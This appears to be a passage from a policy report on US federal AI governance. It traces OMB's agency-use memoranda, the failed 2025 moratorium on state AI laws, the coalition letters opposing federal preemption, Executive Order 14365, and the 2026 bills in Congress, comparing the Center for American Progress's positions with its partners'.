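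OMB justified the national security exception by pointing to the exclusion in Biden's order, which is a good defense of OMB but not of the exception itself. On federal grants, OMB replied that the order and the underlying laws concerned agencies' own use of AI, and it only encouraged agencies to consider the minimum practices when awarding grants. OMB did not cite any legal obstacle to banning particular uses. It thought that agencies could manage the risks case by case and should keep the option of using AI where it was beneficial.

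### The 2025 revision

M-24-10 remained in effect after Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, because OMB had issued it partly under two statutes that require OMB to give agencies guidance on AI, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act. In Executive Order 14179, Trump therefore directed OMB to revise it within 60 days, along with M-24-18, a companion memorandum on buying AI.

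On March 6, 2025, civil society groups sent two letters asking OMB to keep the inventories and the minimum practices. CAP is not on either list of signers.

On April 3, OMB replaced M-24-10 with a new memorandum, M-25-21. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI policies, marks M-24-10 as defunct. The groups got much of what they had asked for in the March letters. Agencies still have Chief AI Officers and still publish yearly inventories. They must still identify their riskiest uses of AI, apply minimum practices to them, and stop any use that does not comply and has no waiver. The practices include testing before launch, impact assessments, monitoring, staff training, human oversight and a way to appeal.

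OMB's main change in terminology was to merge rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one class, "high-impact AI". OMB gave agencies a year, until April 3, 2026, to apply the minimum practices to this class, and let them exempt limited pilot projects.

OMB dropped several practices that had applied only to rights-impacting AI. Agencies no longer have a specific duty to test for and reduce disparities between demographic groups, to notify people when AI contributes to a decision against them, or to let people opt out in favor of a human. Dropping the notice requirement also weakens the right to appeal. Someone whose benefit claim is denied can still ask for human review, but may never learn that software flagged the claim and may not know what to challenge.

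M-25-21 now contains the main rules for agencies' own use of AI. OMB covers purchasing in two other memos, M-25-22, issued the same day, and M-26-04, issued in December 2025. M-26-04 directs agencies to include requirements for truthfulness and ideological neutrality in their contracts for large language models.

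## The campaign against federal bans on state AI laws

OMB's memoranda cover only federal agencies, and the United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI in 2025, so state legislatures set most of the new limits on how landlords, employers and technology companies could use it. In May, House Republicans tried to suspend those state laws for ten years. CAP, CAP Action Fund and their usual partners opposed this, but they did not always sign the same letters or take quite the same position.

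### From the House text to the 99-1 vote

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the moratorium on May 14, 2025, as part of a large budget bill, and the full House passed the bill on May 22. According to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *The Leadership Conference Letter With 50+ Signatures to U.S. Senate*, the moratorium would have stopped states and cities from enforcing laws that restrict or regulate AI or "automated decision systems". It would have applied to both existing and new laws, with a narrow exemption for criminal laws.

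Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need. Every provision in such a bill has to concern the budget, and a ban on state AI laws has no obvious connection to it. Senator Ted Cruz's June 5 version therefore mentioned the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which gives states money for internet access. Alvarez thought this changed little, because the ban would still have bound states that refused the new money. Cruz also left out the exemption for criminal laws.

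The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on what the procedure allows, raised concerns, and Cruz tied the ban more explicitly to broadband funds. The bill added $500 million to the program, but CAP warned that states could risk their share of the full $42.5 billion.

At the end of June, Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed on a five-year version of the moratorium. Blackburn then withdrew her support, saying the compromise could let technology companies continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". On July 1, senators voted 99-1 to remove the moratorium from the bill, which Trump signed three days later.

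### What the wording would have blocked

Utah's H.B. 238, enacted in March 2024, extended the state's definition of child sexual abuse material to include AI-generated images. The House text exempted criminal laws, so Utah prosecutors could probably have kept using H.B. 238. Alvarez warned that the ban in Cruz's version could have overridden it. Cruz probably did not want that result, but without the exemption, prosecutors would have had to argue in court that the law still applied.

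Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing and similar matters. It is a civil law that regulates AI broadly, so the exemption for criminal laws would not have covered it. The Leadership Conference expected the state to lose the power to enforce it. The coalition also feared for laws in Colorado, Washington and Virginia that require independent testing or accuracy standards for facial recognition.

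The moratorium would have exempted laws that "facilitate" AI, but a single law can both help and restrict companies. Utah, for example, has a regulatory sandbox that lets companies test AI under lighter rules while the state monitors the results. A company that disliked the monitoring could have argued that it was regulation. Private parties could have sued to enforce the ban, so a state could have faced lawsuits even if federal officials took no action.

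### Who signed the letters

Demand Progress led a letter to the House on May 19. The National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) contains its text. The Leadership Conference's letter to senators followed in June. Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) went to the Senate on June 25, and another Demand Progress letter with the same title went to Trump on July 23, after reports that his AI Action Plan would include preemption.

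By November, House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. More than 200 organizations signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), which went to congressional leaders on November 19.

| Letter | CAP | CAP Action Fund | AI Now | CDT | Leadership Conference |
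| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 19, to the House | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| June, to the Senate, from the Leadership Conference | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| June 25, to the Senate | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| July 23, to President Trump | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| November 19, on the defense bill | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Public Citizen signed all five letters. The groups did not explain in the letters why the signers changed. AI Now did not sign any of the five alongside CAP or CAP Action Fund, or CAP's two 2023 letters to the White House.

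CAP also opposed the moratorium under its own name. Conner published an article on the House version on May 15, four days before the first letter, and the notes to CAP's report list three more CAP articles from June and July. The report, by Alvarez, came out on November 19, the same day as the letter on the defense bill.

### What the groups argued

The groups' most basic complaint was that Congress would take away state protections without replacing them. In the Center for American Progress' *Congress Must Reject Effort To Block States from Regulating AI*, Alvarez said a moratorium would "freeze progress in the states without offering any federal protections in return". The criticism is hard to dispute for the 2025 moratorium, which contained no federal safeguards.

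The Leadership Conference was most concerned about civil rights enforcement. It cited screening software that had unfairly recommended that landlords reject qualified Black and Latino renters, and automated systems that had cut disabled people off from public benefits. Some state laws already prohibit such discrimination without mentioning AI, and the coalition warned that the ban could make those laws harder to enforce too. It interpreted "automated decision systems" as covering practically anything that runs on a computer.

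Demand Progress and its co-signers went further and called the moratorium a "total immunity provision". They argued that states would often lose the transparency they need to enforce general laws, such as those on negligence or discrimination, which would be a serious loss but not total immunity. For example, a state might suspect that a landlord's software rejects Black applicants more often. Its fair housing law might still apply, but if the state can't enforce a rule requiring companies to test such software and keep the results, it may never be able to prove the case.

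The groups also called the broadband condition "budgetary blackmail". One of their weaker arguments was that preemption contradicted the Trump administration's own memorandum on high-impact AI, M-25-21. Their May, June and July letters described the memorandum as protecting consumers from harm in areas such as employment and lending, but it governs only federal agencies' use of AI. They corrected the description in November.

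Alvarez also argued that the ban would have intruded on powers the Tenth Amendment leaves to the states. This objection is strongest for rules about how a state runs its own courts, such as one Texas court's requirement that lawyers certify they have not used AI to fabricate evidence or citations. It is weaker for laws on private companies, because Congress can usually override state regulation of interstate business.

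### The case for one national standard

Trump wrote in November 2025 that the country needed one federal standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). In the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *After AI Executive Order, Taxpayer Watchdog Calls for Congressionally Enacted National AI* (2025), Juan Londoño called the patchwork an existential threat to the industry and argued that state-by-state rules for earlier digital technologies had cost businesses heavily without protecting consumers. Others emphasize competition abroad. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters, "It is pass/fail versus China" (Bloomberg Law, *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*).

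Alvarez replied that technology companies had helped create the patchwork by opposing federal privacy bills that would have given them a common standard. If state laws really conflicted, Alvarez expected Congress to step in, as it did in the 1990s after courts disagreed about when online platforms were liable for their users' posts. Conner pointed out that states had passed few AI laws compared with the thousands of bills cited in the industry's talking points.

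In 2026, Demand Progress and its co-signers claimed that the few regulatory laws states had passed were "intentionally harmonized, not conflicting". This is somewhat at odds with another of CAP's arguments, that states should try different approaches so that Congress can learn which work. As states experiment more, national companies have more rules to follow.

After the 99-1 vote, some supporters of preemption moved closer to their critics' position. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) describes a new consensus of "no federal AI preemption without a corresponding national framework". This consensus did not settle what the framework would contain or which state laws it would override.

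### Where CAP's report differs from the letters

CAP Action Fund, a separate sister organization of CAP, signed the July letter, which told Trump that there was "no acceptable version of an AI moratorium" and that the signers were united against preemption. Four months later, Alvarez left more room for a deal, writing for CAP that preemption could be appropriate in some cases if it was narrow and came with strong federal protections. Alvarez still opposed every version of the moratorium that Congress had considered.

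Alvarez's models included the Clean Air Act, two federal privacy bills that never passed, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which supporters of preempting AI laws often cite. The tax act stopped states from taxing internet access and had clear guidelines and an expiry date. It is a good example of a limited ban, but it does not show how to pair preemption with federal protections, which is the harder part of CAP's condition. The privacy bills came closer to showing this because they would have set national standards while overriding only some state laws.

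CAP and the groups that wrote the letters also disagreed about what the 99-1 vote meant. In the November letter, the groups called it the most famous instance of the American people rejecting preemption "as a concept". Alvarez thought the moratorium had failed because of vague drafting and the attempt to fit it into reconciliation, not because nearly all senators opposed a ban on state AI laws.

The evidence favors Alvarez. Cruz voted to strike the moratorium he had championed, but later promised to bring it back. Blackburn objected to blocking the states before Congress had passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy, so her objection was about timing and protections. The groups also cited a Gallup poll in which 80 percent of Americans wanted to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, but those respondents could still prefer that Congress write the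 rules.

The AI Now Institute was less willing to trust a federal standard. Its *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* warned that weak standards written by industry could "effectively function as a moratorium". For example, Congress could require companies to publish a safety policy and, in the same law, stop states from requiring any particular safety test. Companies would then have little more to do than under a moratorium. CAP would presumably object to such a law as well, since it asks for strong and enforceable protections, but Alvarez did not set out a test for what counts as strong.

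### Executive Order 14365

Republicans failed to get preemption into the defense bill in early December 2025. On December 11, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". In it, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary to identify "onerous" ones. States with such laws could lose some of their remaining broadband money and other federal grants. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws.

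In the Center for American Progress article *President Trump's AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat*, Conner called the order unlawful because only Congress can preempt state law. He acknowledged that the order did not itself cancel any state law, but saw it mainly as a threat that might lead a state to drop a bill to avoid years of litigation or a loss of funds. He urged states to prepare a joint lawsuit and keep passing AI laws in the meantime.

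The task force was to argue, among other things, that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. Courts have long held that states may not discriminate against or unduly burden trade between states, even where Congress has passed no law. Conner cited an analysis by the Institute for Law and AI that found this argument meritless for the state laws named in an earlier draft of the order. Londoño wanted preemption and supported the task force, but partly shared Conner's criticism of the order's methods. Londoño warned the administration against stretching the interstate commerce doctrine and called the funding conditions a "worrisome weaponization of federal grants".

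Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Executive Order to Combat State AI Regulation* reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said at the signing that the administration would not push back on children's safety laws. But Conner noted that the exemptions for child safety and data centers applied only to the proposal for Congress, and did not prevent lawsuits or funding cuts. The AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* points out that the data center exemption also did not cover general permitting reforms.

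Eight civil rights leaders, including Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference, condemned the order in a joint statement that CAP did not sign. The statement appears on the website of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, on a page that gives the order's number as 14179, which is the number of Trump's January 2025 order on AI. Damon Hewitt, the committee's president, said the order seemed designed to produce no standard at all rather than a single one.

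### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

The White House released its proposal for Congress in March 2026. It recommended that Congress preempt certain state AI laws and legislate in six other areas, including child protection and free speech, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*.

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. They argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a clear national framework could protect Americans and support innovation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have preempted state laws on AI model development for three years. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft also offered federal rules, including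 transparency requirements for the largest developers.

On the day the draft came out, Public Citizen condemned it in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026). According to State Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), 203 legislators from 42 states asked Congress on June 16 to reject the draft's preemption provision. Two days later, more than 130 groups sent congressional leaders Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). AI Now and Public Citizen signed it, but CAP, CAP Action Fund, CDT and the Leadership Conference are not among the listed signatories. Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) says Obernolte and Trahan had introduced the bill, but Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan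 release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) shows that it was a draft for comment.

The dispute was mainly over the word "development". Supporters said states could still regulate how companies deploy AI. The groups answered that a developer can often change what a model does only by changing how it trains the model, so companies could call almost any state rule a rule on development. One example they gave was a ban on models helping users build biological weapons. They also noted that critics of a California children's safety bill, which dealt with deployment, had said it would force companies to change how they trained their models.

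The argument is stronger for some laws than for others. A bank whose model denies loans on the basis of race could stop using the model, which is plainly a matter of deployment. Even if the argument fails in such cases, the groups could still be right that an unclear boundary would discourage enforcement. They expected state attorneys general with small budgets to hesitate before suing very rich companies over it.

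The 2026 letter was also less absolute than the previous year's letters. The groups wanted a federal floor that states could build on, and said Congress should leave state laws alone until it could offer "far stronger protections" in each area. That condition is demanding, but setting one at all brings the signers closer to what Alvarez had written for CAP. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) also thought the draft was worth repairing. Bullock considered it the best federal proposal yet on the safety of the most advanced models, but harmful overall because of its sweeping preemption.

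### The September letter and the bills now before Congress

On September 16, 2026, 20 organizations and five individuals sent the Senate a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that left states free to go further. Their main concern was catastrophic risk from advanced AI, which the 2023 letters to the White House had not covered. Public Citizen and Demand Progress Action signed, but CAP, CAP Action Fund and AI Now did not.

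Six days later, CAP published Alvarez and Conner's report *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*. It opposes a Cruz bill that would let the government suspend federal rules that AI companies say are holding them back. CAP's most recent direct statement on preempting state laws seems to be Conner's article on the December 2025 order, in which he wrote that a federal framework "may or may not" eventually include preemption.

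The main bills have since moved away from preemption. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals as of December 4: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would let the government block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws, but none has passed.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto the bills they pass. In the Cato Institute article *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londoño (2026) expects the threat of a veto to favor lighter regulation. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes two possible majorities, one of progressive Democrats and populist Republicans who would restrain the technology companies, and one of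 moderates from both parties who would speed up AI adoption.
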